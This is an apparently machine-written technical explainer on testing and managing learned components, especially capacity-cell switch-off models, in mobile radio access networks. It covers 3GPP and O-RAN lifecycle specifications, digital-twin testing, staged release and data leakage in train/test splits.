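# Model lifecycle management for AI in radio access networks: testing learned components in a digital twin before live deployment

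## Radio access networks and the learned components that run in them

A radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network, made up mainly of base stations, that connects user devices such as phones and modems by radio to the operator's core network. Operators have long run base stations with fixed rules and hand-set thresholds. They now leave some decisions to trained models, such as where to aim an antenna beam, when to move a phone to another cell, and which cells to turn off at night. A learned component is a trained model together with the software that turns its output into a prediction or a control action. Model lifecycle management covers training, testing, deploying, monitoring, updating and withdrawing the model. Some of the testing can take place in a digital twin, a software replica of the network that the component will later control.

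### Base stations, cells and measurements

*Virtualizing RAN* (Barker, 2025) divides a conventional base station into a router that links the site to the rest of the network, a baseband unit that does the digital processing, a radio unit that amplifies and filters the signal, and the antennas. The antennas usually face three directions, called sectors. Within a sector, each carrier (a band of frequencies on which the site transmits) forms a separate cell. Barker's example 4G base station has three sectors with five carriers each, for a total of fifteen cells. One tower can host several base stations.

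A cell's range and data rate depend on its frequency. A 700 MHz signal travels for kilometres, but Barker puts the limit of such a carrier near 40 megabits per second. A 28 GHz carrier can deliver gigabits per second, but its signal fades within about 150 metres once something blocks the line of sight. Operators therefore use low frequencies for coverage cells, which have to reach everyone, and add capacity cells at higher frequencies where there is a lot of traffic. *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps* (Kryszkiewicz, Kułacz and colleagues, 2026) studied a part of Deutsche Telekom's network where 13 base stations had 15 coverage cells at 773 MHz and 45 capacity cells at two higher frequencies.

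A cell shares out its carrier in resource blocks. In 4G a block is 180 kilohertz wide, a 20 MHz carrier has 100 of them, and the base station's scheduler reassigns them among devices every millisecond. The load of a cell is the fraction in use, averaged over some reporting period:

$$\ell = \frac{\text{resource blocks in use}}{\text{resource blocks available}}$$

Signal quality, the strength of the wanted signal relative to interference and noise, limits how many bits fit into a block. Throughput, the bits per second that a device receives, depends on the number of blocks it gets and the bits in each. When a cell fills up, every device gets fewer blocks, which is why *Energy savings under performance constraints via carrier shutdown with Bayesian learning* (2023) treats high load as a sign of poor service and caps the load. Operators also count dropped connections, which break off before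 the user ends them. Counters and averages of this kind are called key performance measurements (KPMs), and they can be coarse. *A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints* (Reiss, Catalan-Cid and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a European operator with one value per cell every 15 minutes.

### Where learned components run

The O-RAN Alliance, an association of operators and equipment makers, publishes specifications that let software from different suppliers control the same base stations. The *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), the alliance's text as published by the European standards institute ETSI, sorts control loops by speed. Loops inside the base station can run in under 10 milliseconds. Two RAN intelligent controllers (RICs), platforms that host control applications, sit above the base station and handle slower loops. The near-real-time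 RIC handles loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and the non-real-time RIC handles anything slower.

A model that chooses antenna beams has to run inside the base station. Its choice reaches the radio unit over the open fronthaul, which connects that unit to the processing unit behind it. Outside developers have little access to control loops faster than 10 milliseconds. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) listed custom loops at this speed as unsupported, and *SoK* (2026) still places dApps, the applications researchers have proposed for this layer, outside the two standard controllers.

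Applications on the near-real-time controller are called xApps. A traffic-steering xApp, for instance, reads measurements for each cell or device and hands devices over from a crowded cell to a neighbour with spare capacity. It does both through the E2 interface, which connects the controller to the base stations.

The non-real-time controller is part of the operator's management system, and the applications that run on it are called rApps. An rApp might forecast the load of every cell in a city and set an energy-saving policy, which goes to the near-real-time controller over the A1 interface. The management system can also configure network elements directly over the O1 interface.

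ETSI requires base stations to keep serving users if the near-real-time controller fails, though they may lose some optimization. A1 policies are temporary, must not be critical to traffic, and are lost when that controller restarts. These provisions limit the damage from a crash but offer little protection against a component that runs normally and issues bad commands. An acknowledgement from the base station is also weak evidence that a command had the intended effect. *SoK* points out that an accepted command and a later change in the KPMs are separate events, and that confirming the effect on service requires checking the outcome.

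### A component that switches off capacity cells

Cell switching is a good example to follow from training into service because the idea is simple and the mistakes are easy to picture. 3GPP, the partnership that writes the 4G and 5G specifications, treats it as a typical case. *Specification level requirements*, iTecSpec's web copy of a 3GPP text on energy efficiency, describes turning off "capacity boosters" when demand is low and turning them back on when needed, while the coverage cells stay on.

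Reiss and colleagues worked with 70 5G cells at 24 urban sites and developed a model that predicts whether a 5G cell must stay on. For each decision, the model receives values from the last ten quarter-hours for the load of the 5G cell, the loads of up to five 4G cells in the same sector, and the throughput that the operator wants to guarantee. It outputs the probability that the 5G cell must stay on for the next quarter-hour, and the cell switches off if this probability is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold prevents some wrong switch-offs but reduces savings, and the operator can adjust it without retraining the model.

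In a network with both controllers, the work can be split between them. In *Demo* (2026), from the BeGREEN research project, a model forecasts each cell's load, an rApp picks the candidates and writes an A1 policy, and an xApp carries out the policy over E2. *ONDT* (2026) uses a trained model only for the decision to switch a cell off. Its rApp switches the cell back on when users' actual throughput falls too low. Devices have to leave a cell before it shuts down, so Kryszkiewicz and colleagues use a separate traffic-steering xApp to hand them over, and the base station then switches off the empty cell.

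The obvious alternative to a learned component is a rule, such as the baseline in *Maximising Energy Efficiency in Large-Scale Open RAN* (2025). Under that rule, a small cell sleeps when no device is attached to it, and one wakes when the nearby large cell is full. A learned component has to outperform a rule like this to be worth the extra effort, and such a rule can also serve as the fallback when the operator disables the model.

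Reiss and colleagues estimate that switching off a cell saves 133 watt-hours per quarter-hour, so a cell that is off for eight hours a night saves about 4.3 kilowatt-hours. For 5,000 cells over a full year, their estimates run from 4.1 to 16.5 gigawatt-hours, depending on how strictly the operator protects throughput. At their price of €95 per megawatt-hour, that is roughly €0.4 million to €1.6 million a year, or €80 to €310 per cell. (The paper gives €1.67 million for the top case, but 16.5 gigawatt-hours at that price comes to €1.57 million.) These are upper bounds because they leave out the extra power that 4G cells use when they take over the traffic, which the operator had no energy counters to measure.

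In Kryszkiewicz and colleagues' simulated network, average power fell by 28%, from 44.09 to 31.79 kilowatts, when they let outage rise from 9.3% to 13.1%. Outage here means the share of users who do not get the full throughput they requested, most of whom are still connected. Their two applications use adjustable thresholds instead of a trained model to keep their behaviour explainable to operators.

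The most common harm is probably an overloaded neighbour. Say that the remaining cell has $N$ resource blocks with $n_1$ in use, and the closing cell has $n_2$ in use. The new load is

$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_1 + k\,n_2}{N}$$

where $k$ is the number of blocks the remaining cell needs to carry what one block carried before. Take a capacity cell with 100 blocks at 20% load above a coverage cell with 50 blocks at 60%. With $k = 1$ the coverage cell ends up at $(30 + 20)/50 = 100\%$. If the capacity cell had the better signal and $k$ is 1.5, demand reaches 120% of what the cell can carry. A cell that is four-fifths idle was not safe to switch off.

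A worse error is to shut down a cell serving an area that no other cell covers. *Data-driven Energy Efficiency Modelling in Large-scale Networks* (2024) describes the resulting coverage holes. It also describes a slower failure, in which the shutdown causes no problems at first, but traffic grows and the cell is not reactivated in time.

An energy-saving application can also switch the same cell off and on repeatedly. When the cell goes off, its neighbour fills up, so the cell comes back on. Both loads then drop, and the conditions for switching off hold again. Every round forces devices through handovers. Kryszkiewicz and colleagues suppress this with a timer that blocks further changes to a cell and its neighbours for a fixed period. A second application can cause the same oscillation. For example, an xApp that maximizes throughput may keep turning on the cells that the energy-saving one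 turns off.

### Why this is hard to test

The component works in a closed loop, in which its actions change the network and the changed measurements become its next inputs. A recording of last month's traffic contains the loads that occurred with the cell on, but not what would have happened in the neighbouring cells with it off. Reiss and colleagues had to calculate that by assuming the 5G load moved to the 4G cells and estimating throughput from the resulting load, so the "correct" decisions in their training data are themselves estimates.

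The inputs are also incomplete. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists delayed measurements, aggregated measurements, and independently developed applications that act on the same resources among the practical obstacles to learned control. Aggregation alone can hide congestion. A cell that is full for 3 minutes of a 15-minute period and at 10% load for the other 12 reports an average load of 28%.

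Cells can't be tested one at a time, either. Suppose two capacity cells overlap the coverage cell from the example above, and switching off each would add 12 blocks to the 30 in use. Switching off one brings the coverage cell to 84% of its capacity, which may be tolerable, but switching off both brings it to 108%. The 45 capacity cells in the Deutsche Telekom area allow $2^{45}$ combinations of on and off, or about 35 trillion, without counting changes in traffic.

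That leaves trials on the live network, where errors affect paying customers. A phone in a coverage hole cannot place ordinary calls, and an emergency call gets through only if another operator's network covers that spot. *Research Report on Digital Twin RAN Use Cases* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds that training and testing on the physical network is slow and costly and covers only situations that have already occurred. It also reports that operators choose conservative settings for learned energy-saving components, and accept smaller savings, because nobody can guarantee how those components will behave. Better testing that let operators relax these settings would save money even if it never caught an outage. The report's prediction that digital twins will "fundamentally overcome" these problems is a strong claim, and some of its contributors sell simulation and test products.

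### Simulators, emulators and digital twins

A simulator represents behaviour with a mathematical model, such as a formula for how a signal weakens with distance or a random process for where users appear. An emulator runs software that replicates the behaviour of a real component, so a controller can exchange real protocol messages with it. Both definitions follow ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Management aspects of Network Digital Twins* (2026), the published edition of a 3GPP specification.

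Kryszkiewicz and colleagues got their energy and outage figures from a simulator that generated random users in 5,346 map squares. They then connected the applications to a commercial controller and a network emulator from the test company Keysight to see whether the messages worked over the O-RAN interfaces. Emulators can also produce performance figures. *A Unified E2E Energy Efficiency Testing Framework for Open RAN* (2026) reports up to 57% better energy efficiency at low load for a cell-switching xApp and rApp, with user throughput essentially unaffected. That result holds for the cell layout and traffic that the testers configured, which may be quite different from those in an operator's own network.

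ETSI's twin specification defines a digital twin as a virtual replica of a mobile network, or of part of one, "that captures its attributes, behaviour and interactions". The replica may use simulation, emulation, trained models or a mixture. Its connection to the particular network it replicates makes it a twin, and through that connection it takes in the network's configuration, performance measurements, fault data and traces. *Network Digital Twin for 6G and Beyond* (Tran, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes twins from ordinary simulators by continuous synchronization. A twin changes along with the network, while an ordinary simulator typically works offline from preset assumptions. By that standard the Deutsche Telekom simulation is not a twin, even though its cell sites are real and its traffic statistics come from a real 24-hour dataset, because nothing updates it when the network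 changes.

Definitions differ on whether a digital twin may also configure the live network. Tran and colleagues describe a two-way flow in which validated settings go from the twin back into the network, and Sun and colleagues describe something similar. In the 3GPP specification, twins support decisions but do not configure the live network themselves, which is enough for testing. The specification gives energy saving as an example. The operator describes which cells the energy-saving function may group together and what throughput users must keep, the twin runs the function under those settings, and the operator gets a report of the effect on the simulated network.

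How far to trust that report depends on the twin's fidelity, or how closely its outputs match the real network's measurements under the same conditions. A twin test is therefore one of several stages. The 3GPP and O-RAN specifications have their own names for these stages, but for the cell-switching component they amount to the following.

| Stage | What engineers do | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fit the model to recorded loads and estimated outcomes | Can past measurements predict when a capacity cell is safe to switch off? |
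| Offline test | Run the model on recorded weeks that it has not seen | How often is it right when its decisions have no effect on its inputs? |
| Twin test | Let it switch cells in a replica of the network | What happens to neighbouring cells, and to its own later inputs, once it acts? |
| Staged release | Record its outputs on live data without applying them, then let it control a few live cells | Does the real network respond as the twin predicted? |
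| Monitoring | Compare service and savings with expectations, and keep a fallback ready | Have the network or its traffic changed so much that the earlier results no longer hold? |

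## The model lifecycle in the 3GPP and O-RAN specifications

3GPP and the O-RAN Alliance each describe how a model gets from training into service, and their steps roughly match the five stages above. The 3GPP specification is TS 28.105, available as ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025). The alliance's documents are a workflow description from Working Group 2, newer specifications for the interface that rApps use, and two research reports on digital twins. The specifications standardize how an operator's software requests training or a test, reads the result, and loads or disables a model. They do not set the score a cell-switching model must reach before it controls real cells.

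ETSI's edition is version 19.3.0, from October 2025, and 3GPP has since revised the text. Nokia's *Use case ambiguities and descriptions* (2026), a request for corrections, lists 19.4.0 as the current version in February 2026. *Replace TS28105_AiMlNrm.yaml with the latest version in R19* (ruiyue, 2026) then updated the machine-readable interface file to 19.5.0, changing a few lines about training and none about emulation.

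### Producers and consumers

TS 28.105 treats each step as a service that a producer offers to a consumer. The producer is a software function, such as one that trains models. The consumer is whoever uses the service, such as the operator, a management application or another network function. If an operator buys a cell-switching model from an equipment vendor, the producer will often be the vendor's training software and the consumer the operator's management system.

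In 3GPP specifications, "shall" marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation. A typical obligation in TS 28.105 is that the testing producer shall have a capability that lets an authorized consumer request a test. The vendor therefore has to build the test function, but an operator that never requested a test would break none of these requirements.

The specification does not standardize the ML model itself. It defines an ML model as "a manageable representation of an ML model algorithm" and notes that the algorithm is proprietary. Under the specification, models are not expected to move between vendors' functions, so an operator that wants to run a vendor's model in its own twin may also need the vendor's inference software.

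3GPP's general description of the 5G radio network takes the same approach. According to *38.300v19.3.0*, School of Specs' web copy of that text, base stations can use predictions from their neighbours as input, but the interfaces within the RAN do not carry model-specific performance information. A base station may therefore receive a neighbour's forecast of 70% load for the next quarter-hour without information on how often such forecasts have been wrong.

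For the RAN, the specifications allow three arrangements:

- The management system both trains the model and runs it.
- The management system trains the model and a base station runs it.
- The base station does both.

If training and inference share a location, deployment may not be a separate step, so the operator loses an obvious checkpoint for stopping a bad model.

### Training

Either the consumer or the producer can start training. The consumer's request specifies the type of inference it wants, or the existing model it wants retrained, along with performance requirements. The request may also list sources of training data. The producer tells the consumer whether it accepts the request. It may use all, some or none of the suggested data, and can add its own. The producer may also start retraining without a request when performance falls below thresholds that the consumer has configured.

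The producer then sends a training report. TS 28.105 requires this report to include the model's score on the training data, but makes its score on the validation data optional. Validation data here is a portion of the same dataset that the producer sets aside for checks during training. The validation score would seem more important, since a model that has merely memorized its examples can score well on the training data. The specification recommends that producers report both scores and the ratio in which they split the data, but it is safer for an operator that wants these figures to require them in the contract.

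If the model performs poorly in validation, the producer adjusts it and tries again. The text also lists faulty inputs, such as imprecise measurements, missing values and late records, as a risk. A model trained on clean data can learn to depend on a few precise inputs and then make large errors when one of them is corrupted, even if other sources still carry the correct information. The training function should therefore check its data for errors and notify the consumer if it has trained a model on inconsistent records.

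Each model also carries a description of its context, meaning the conditions under which it was trained and those in which it should run. The specification's example is a model for a central business district where users move at no more than 30 kilometres per hour, which a consumer with a rural network would not want. The description lets an operator filter out unsuitable models if the vendor fills it in properly.

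### Testing

Testing comes after validation and uses data not used in training. The consumer can request a test after it receives the training report, or the producer can start one under a policy that the consumer has set, such as a permitted time window and a maximum number of test iterations. The test report has two mandatory fields, the performance score and the test results, which include the model's output for every example. If the score is too low, the consumer can request retraining with particular data or requirements. The producer can also start retraining if the consumer gave it the requirements in advance.

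TS 28.105 lists the indicators that a report might use, including accuracy, precision, recall and several measures of average error. The consumer can ask which ones the producer supports and choose among them. The specification has no list of indicators for energy saving and sets no minimum value for any indicator.

The specification allows the training producer to also be the testing producer, so a vendor can test its own model. This is not necessarily a problem, because the report includes the individual outputs, which an operator with the same test data could check if it chose to.

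A producer can test several models jointly, for example when one forecasts load and another uses the forecast to choose cells. The training function defines which models belong to each group. Joint testing therefore suits models that a vendor designed to work together. It is less likely to cover an energy-saving model from one supplier and a traffic-steering model from another, even though both may well act on the same cells.

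### Inference emulation

Inference emulation is the closest step in TS 28.105 to a twin test. The producer runs the trained model in an emulated environment to see how it performs before deployment. According to clause 6.3, this is done because performance in the production network is hard to predict when that network differs from the training environment, and a model that goes straight from testing into production may do damage.

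A model can fail by missing its target for inference performance or by harming other functions that already work. Recorded data cannot reveal the second kind of failure, such as when a traffic-steering application responds badly to a cell disappearing. Emulation could reveal it if the environment included that application.

According to a note in TS 28.105, emulation is an optional step in the lifecycle. All three requirements on the emulation producer are recommendations. The producer should let a consumer request emulation reports, receive them and select an environment. By contrast, the main requirements on testing and loading models are mandatory.

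Clause 6.3 sets neither a pass mark nor a minimum level of fidelity. It refers to environments that emulate the expected conditions "to different extents" and lets the consumer choose among them and configure settings such as the emulation's scope and duration. An environment with three cells and constant traffic would satisfy the clause, as would a detailed replica of a whole city. The consumer can choose the more detailed environment only if the producer offers one and describes it accurately.

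The technical definitions later in the document are thin too. They include an object for the emulation function, but this object has no attributes of its own beyond those that every managed function inherits. The definitions mention an emulation report without giving it any fields, and a note puts the way of triggering an emulation out of scope. Two vendors could both comply while using different commands to start a run and producing reports that an operator cannot compare. Testing is in better shape, with a request, a status and a report that all have defined fields. (Even there the text has slips. At one point it instructs a consumer that wants a test to create a *training* request.)

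When a model fails emulation, the lifecycle description calls for retraining. This is often reasonable, but the failure may also come from a cell-switching component's decision threshold, or from its timer against repeated switching if it has one. If the timer is too short, even a better model may switch cells back and forth. The twin may also be wrong, for instance by placing users where there are none. Engineers have to find the cause before they retrain the model, and the specification contains no procedure for doing so.

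### Deployment and updates

Deployment in TS 28.105 mostly means loading, which makes the model available to the function that will run it. The consumer can request loading, follow its progress, and suspend or cancel it. The specification leaves the transfer method open. Once a model is loaded into several inference functions, the consumer can activate each copy separately. An operator can use this to confine a new model to a few sites, but the specification does not define such a canary release or recommend a size for it.

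The producer may also load a model on its own initiative, but only when all the conditions in a loading policy set by the consumer hold. Example conditions are a threshold for the new model's test performance, a threshold for the current model's performance, and permitted loading times. This policy is probably the strongest gate in the specification, since it can stop an automatic release. The examples do not include a good emulation result, so an operator that wants to require one would have to agree on it with the vendor.

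A request to update a model can include a minimum gain. If $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ are the performance of the old and new versions and $\theta$ is the threshold, the producer may apply the new version only if

$$P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}} \geq \theta$$

With $\theta = 0$ the producer should apply the update even without a noticeable gain.

How useful this rule is depends on what $P$ measures. Suppose the old cell-switching model makes 600 errors in 10,000 test decisions, and 100 of them are wrong switch-offs. The new model makes 400 errors, but 250 of them are wrong switch-offs. Accuracy has risen from 94% to 96%, so the new model passes a threshold of one percentage point. But it makes two and a half times as many wrong switch-offs, which can overload a neighbouring cell. An operator could avoid this by setting a separate limit on wrong switch-offs, which the specification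 permits but does not suggest.

TS 28.105 also recommends a register of models that records the version, date, target function and intended environment of each. The register lets an operator find and reload an earlier model when a newer one turns out to be worse.

### Inference

Once the model is active, its consumer can obtain its outputs, performance data and a record of the actions that other functions took in response. The consumer may decide not to act on an output, for example because it lacks confidence in that output. An operator could use this option to run a model in shadow mode, although the specification's definitions do not include that term either.

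The producer evaluates performance by comparing the model's output with later measurements, at intervals that the operator can set. A load forecast is easy to score, since if the model predicted 40% and the cell reported 55%, the error is 15 percentage points. A decision to switch off a cell is harder to score, because nobody can measure what would have happened with the cell on. When other functions carry out a model's output, the specification also requires the producer to evaluate the related network performance. This helps, but throughput may also drop because of a football match or another application.

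One clause covers models that make a live network perform worse. Without interrupting service, the operator can either deactivate the inference function and return to conventional operation or replace the model with an earlier one that performed better. The management system should also help the operator identify which model may be causing a decline. The clause does not specify how to separate the effects of several models on the same cells, which may be the hardest part.

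For energy saving inside base stations, the specification lets the consumer monitor network performance and turn the learned function on or off. The consumer can also write a policy under which the producer does this automatically. The operator has to supply a number for the policy, such as the fraction of users below the guaranteed throughput.

### Models that learn from their own actions

Reinforcement learning fits this sequence less well. A reinforcement learning model takes actions, receives rewards based on the results, and gradually becomes more likely to choose actions that lead to higher rewards. A cell-switching model might receive a positive reward for saving energy and a negative one when users have poor throughput. TS 28.105 leaves states, actions and rewards to the implementation, so the vendor decides how to weigh energy savings against throughput.

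The specification distinguishes online and offline modes. In online mode, the model learns while it acts, so testing and emulation may not exist as separate steps. The current release does not support online mode. In offline mode, a training function trains the model on data that another function has collected, and the resulting model can go through testing and emulation before deployment.

The data for offline training may still come from a live network rather than a simulator. In the scheme in TS 28.105, an earlier version of the model may have acted in a live part of the network while a separate function recorded the rewards. The specification notes that exploration, in which a model tries actions to learn their effects, can degrade service, so it recommends letting the consumer limit the settings the model may try and the parts of the network it may affect.

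A consumer can also state a preference for a simulated environment or the live network, if the producer supports both. For the live network, it can add requirements such as a minimum performance level or a maximum rate of deterioration. If the model still behaves unexpectedly, the options are to switch to a conventional method, end the learning process, or return to the previous time step, which restores the settings but not any calls users lost in the meantime.

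### The digital twin as a managed service

The 3GPP twin specification from the previous section is TS 28.561, which ETSI published as version 19.2.0 in April 2026. It gives the management system two main objects. The twin function represents a twin and the part of the network it covers. The twin job represents a task for that twin and describes the inputs, the desired outputs and the requirements for carrying it out. A report returns the results as output data points.

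The energy-saving test described earlier would be one such job, and its outputs could include the load of each coverage cell and the energy use of each site. The operator could then submit a second job with a stricter throughput guarantee and compare the reports. The main practical benefit of standardizing the job is probably that the operator does not have to ask a vendor to set up a special simulation each time.

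The specification has a use case for creating and removing twins and another for synchronizing them with the network. Synchronization matters because a test on an outdated twin can give the wrong answer even if the twin calculates the loads correctly. For example, if engineers take a coverage cell out of service at nine in the morning and the twin last copied the configuration at midnight, a test at ten will send traffic to a cell that is no longer in service.

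Four use cases concern verification:

- a general one
- the network's response to events
- network configurations
- configurations of automation functions

The last is the closest to a cell-switching test, while the one on events could cover a sudden crowd at a station. Related use cases cover evaluating high-risk operations and failures, including signalling storms, in which many devices send control messages at once. Another covers inducing network problems in the twin, which lets an operator avoid inducing them on a network serving customers.

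TS 28.561 also covers the generation of training data, which could supply the outcomes that recordings lack. But if the same twin is used for both training and testing, the tests may miss the twin's errors. For example, a coverage cell may be using 30 of its 50 resource blocks when a capacity cell using 10 blocks is switched off and its users move to the coverage cell. If the twin assumes that each moved block needs one block on the coverage cell, it predicts $(30 + 10)/50 = 80\%$ load. If the users actually need 1.8 blocks for each one they had, the load will be $(30 + 18)/50 = 96\%$. A model trained on the twin's data will learn to treat this switch-off as safe, and a test in the same twin will appear to confirm this because it uses the same assumption.

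Vendors decide how to build the twin, and different methods can give quite different results for the same cells. TS 28.561 has a use case for synchronization but none specifically for measuring fidelity. TS 28.105 does not list TS 28.561 among its references, so a twin is only one possible environment for inference emulation, and a vendor may offer something much simpler.

Two other documents cover network digital twins more generally. The ITU's telecommunication standards body published Y.3090, which gives requirements and an architecture for digital twin networks, in 2022. ETSI's network automation group, ZSM, published a report on network digital twins, GR ZSM 015, in 2024. Both are useful for vocabulary and overall structure, but neither was written as a release test for a RAN model.

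### Different groups, different terms

The 3GPP groups that have written about AI have not always used the same terminology. In TS 28.105, the network management group, SA5, makes testing a separate step after training. In TR 38.843, a study of models for the air interface, the radio group RAN1 defined testing as a subprocess of training. If a vendor says it has "completed training", it may therefore be unclear whether that includes testing.

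3GPP began a study of these differences, TR 22.850. A December 2024 working text, 3GPP's *draft pCR TR22.850 chapter 6* (2024), sets the aim of identifying misalignments and inconsistencies in AI work across the organization. It combines contributions from companies including NEC, OPPO, Nokia, China Telecom and Lenovo, and requires early coordination with the radio groups on anything related to the RAN. The December 2025 draft, 3GPP's *TR 22.850* (2025), has separate entries for RAN1 and RAN3 terminology. A study can recommend common definitions, but each group would still have to change its own specifications to adopt them.

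Work on the management specifications is also continuing. *AI/ML Management* (Al-Kanani and Yao, 2025), presented at a workshop with ETSI's ZSM group in July 2025, covers the five steps of TS 28.105 and plans for Release 20, the next set of 3GPP specifications. 3GPP's *TR 28.882* (2025), an early outline from October 2025, is also organized by lifecycle step and begins with training. For now, a contract between an operator and a vendor should probably include its own definitions of "validation", "testing" and "emulation".

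### The O-RAN workflow

The O-RAN Alliance's Working Group 2, which is responsible for the non-real-time controller, described its workflow in a document (version 1.03, 2021). In that document, the training host is where a model learns and the inference host is where it runs. The training host is generally part of the management system, and the inference host can be either the non-real-time or the near-real-time controller. *Understanding O-RAN* reported in 2022 that the alliance had marked inference in the base station's processing units for further study, whereas 3GPP's arrangements explicitly include it.

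Before deployment, the management system checks what an inference host can do, including its processing power, the model formats it supports and the data available to it. This helps avoid mismatches, such as deploying a model that needs load data for five neighbouring cells every 15 minutes on a host that receives data for only three.

Engineers then train and validate the model. In O-RAN's workflow, validation determines whether a model is ready for release, so it is closer to 3GPP's testing than to 3GPP's validation. A model that fails goes back for redesign or retraining, while one that passes enters a catalogue in the management system, from which the operator can select it for deployment.

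Under the workflow, engineers must train and test a model before it enters the network, a rule that TS 28.105 states less plainly. This includes reinforcement learning models, which may continue to learn in service only if they have first been trained offline. The rule prevents a cell-switching model from starting with random decisions on real cells, but it does not specify how good the offline result must be or whether the test must include a closed loop. A model with one successful run on last month's data could therefore meet it.

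An operator can install a container image, which packages the model with its surrounding software as an xApp or rApp, or send only a model file to an inference environment that is already running. Model files are smaller and quicker to replace, but replacing one leaves the surrounding software in the learned component unchanged. If the new model's probabilities run slightly lower than the old one's, that software will switch off more cells at the same threshold. A test of the new file should therefore include the version of the surrounding software that the live network uses.

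Once a model is in service, the host reports on its performance, and the management system can request retraining, select another model from the catalogue or terminate the model. To terminate it, the management system needs the model's termination conditions, which indicate when the model is no longer working properly. As with 3GPP's thresholds, somebody has to choose these conditions for each use. For cell switching, one condition might be that more than 2% of users fall below the guaranteed throughput for three quarter-hours in a row. Both numbers are arbitrary, and a careful operator would derive them from its own network.

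The workflow resembles MLOps, the practice software companies use to manage models in data centres. *An Overview and Solution for Democratizing AI Workflows at the Network Edge* (2024) compares the two, surveys open-source tools and uses the results to design NAOMI, a system for managing models near the base stations. It describes model management as mature in the cloud but still an open challenge in networks. Operators cannot adopt the cloud tools unchanged, because a bad cell-switching decision changes the conditions for every application that uses the neighbouring cells, whereas a bad recommendation on a shopping site loses a sale.

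More recent O-RAN texts turn parts of the workflow into interfaces. An rApp communicates with the non-real-time controller over R1, whose services include registering models and requesting training. ETSI has republished the alliance's documents on this interface:

- ETSI's *O-RAN R1 interface General Aspects and Principles* (2026), from February, contains version 11.00 of the alliance's text.
- ETSI's *O-RAN R1 interface Use Cases and Requirements* (2026), also from February, contains version 10.00.
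- ETSI's *O-RAN R1 interface Application Protocols for R1 Services* (2026), from March, contains version 8.00.

ETSI adopted these texts unchanged and disclaims any warranty, including fitness for a particular purpose. A common interface should make it easier to run one supplier's rApp on another supplier's controller, but does little to establish whether the model inside the rApp makes good decisions.

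### O-RAN's reports on digital twins

The alliance has discussed twins mainly in its next Generation Research Group, which studies ideas for 6G and later standards. Sun and colleagues, whose report on use cases appeared in the previous section, also looked for gaps in the O-RAN standards. The O-RAN Alliance's *Digital Twin RAN Use Cases*, a summary of that work, lists the five uses that came out on top in a survey of the O-RAN community:

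- training, evaluating and testing AI models
- automating network tests
- planning networks
- saving energy
- optimizing individual sites

The cell-switching component falls under at least two of these, since it is a model that needs testing and its purpose is to save energy.

A second report, *Digital Twin RAN*, followed in October 2024. Kundu (2024) edited its contributions from eleven companies on the technologies that such a twin needs. The contributors include the operators Bell Canada, China Mobile, Rakuten and Verizon, as well as equipment, chip and test companies. That breadth suggests interest, at least in principle. But these are research reports, which feed into later standards work and place no obligation on vendors, so an operator cannot demand compliance with them as it can with an interface specification.

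### The stages side by side

The table compares the operator's stages with the two sets of specifications. Its last column lists decisions that an operator and its vendors still have to make, preferably before the first test result arrives, because after that someone may have an interest in counting the result as a pass.

| Operator's stage | 3GPP step | O-RAN step | Left to operator and vendor |
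|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Model training, with validation on part of the same dataset | Offline training on the training host | Which weeks and cells to include, and how to estimate the right decision where no record exists |
| Offline test | Model testing on separate data | Validation, then publication in the catalogue | Indicators and pass marks, the limit on wrong switch-offs, and whether someone other than the vendor checks the result |
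| Twin test | Inference emulation, which is optional and may use a TS 28.561 twin | No separate step in the workflow, though the research reports propose twins for this | Minimum fidelity, traffic and failure scenarios, other applications to include, and who accepts the report |
| Staged release | Model loading and activation | Deployment as a container image or a model file | Length of shadow mode, choice of the first live cells, and who approves each extension |
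| Monitoring | Performance evaluation, updating and deactivation during inference | Performance feedback, then retraining, reselection or termination | Alarm thresholds, how to trace a decline to one model, and who may order the fallback at night |

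## Training and offline testing on recorded data

The records available for training are mostly KPM counters, traces and configuration logs. Traces record individual devices or events, such as a handover. Configuration logs list changes to a cell's settings, including the times when it was off.

For *Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023), Palaios, Vielhaus and colleagues collected data at several of these levels in a private 4G network of ten cells near Nuremberg. The standard base station averages arrived every 15 minutes, phones reported signal strength once a second, and measuring equipment in four cars recorded it every 10 milliseconds. A model that predicted download speed from signal measurements alone was off by 6.21 megabits per second on average. Adding each cell's throughput and number of active devices cut the error to 2.93 megabits per second.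 But the added throughput figures had a resolution of one second, so an operator whose counters update every 15 minutes shouldn't expect the same gain.

Useful configuration logs are harder to find, because operators rarely change settings just to see what happens. *Offline Contextual Bandits for Wireless Network Optimization* (2021) used an unusually rich one, with 295,000 changes to 14 settings across 2,945 4G cells. The log covered only nine days, so it included at most two weekends, and the effects of the changes were visible only in hourly counters.

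Engineers need the configuration log even for a simple load forecast. When a capacity cell is off, it carries no traffic, however many people nearby are using their phones. A model trained on traffic records from those periods without the log will predict no demand at the hours when the old rule switched the cell off.

### Splitting the data by time and site

3GPP's testing step uses data that was not used in training, but a test row can still be almost identical to a training row. Suppose engineers randomly assign 70% of the rows to training and 30% to testing. If a cell reports every 15 minutes, a test row has a $1 - 0.3^2 = 91\%$ chance that at least one of the two adjacent quarter-hours is in the training set. Load usually changes little in 15 minutes, so a flexible model can score well by memorizing the neighbouring rows, a problem called leakage. Input windows that cover the last ten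 quarter-hours, like those of Reiss and colleagues, make leakage worse because the load that the model must predict at 10:00 is an input in the row for 10:15.

Palaios and colleagues measured the effect by training the same type of model on the same features with four different splits. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in download speed that the model explains, and a perfect score is 1.

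| Split | Average error (Mbit/s) | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows, 70% for training | 1.58 | 0.97 |
| Ten time blocks per drive, 70% for training | 2.46 | 0.93 |
| First half of each drive for training, second half for testing | 3.66 | 0.86 |
| Whole drives, about 70% for training | 4.50 | 0.88 |

The random split gives less than half the error of the split by time. Leakage probably explains only part of this difference. The split by time also leaves less data for training, and the second half of a drive was the return journey, with different radio conditions. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) separates these causes with a control test that uses training sets of the same sizes as the test by time but puts the rows in random order. Any gap that remains between the two tests comes from the time order.

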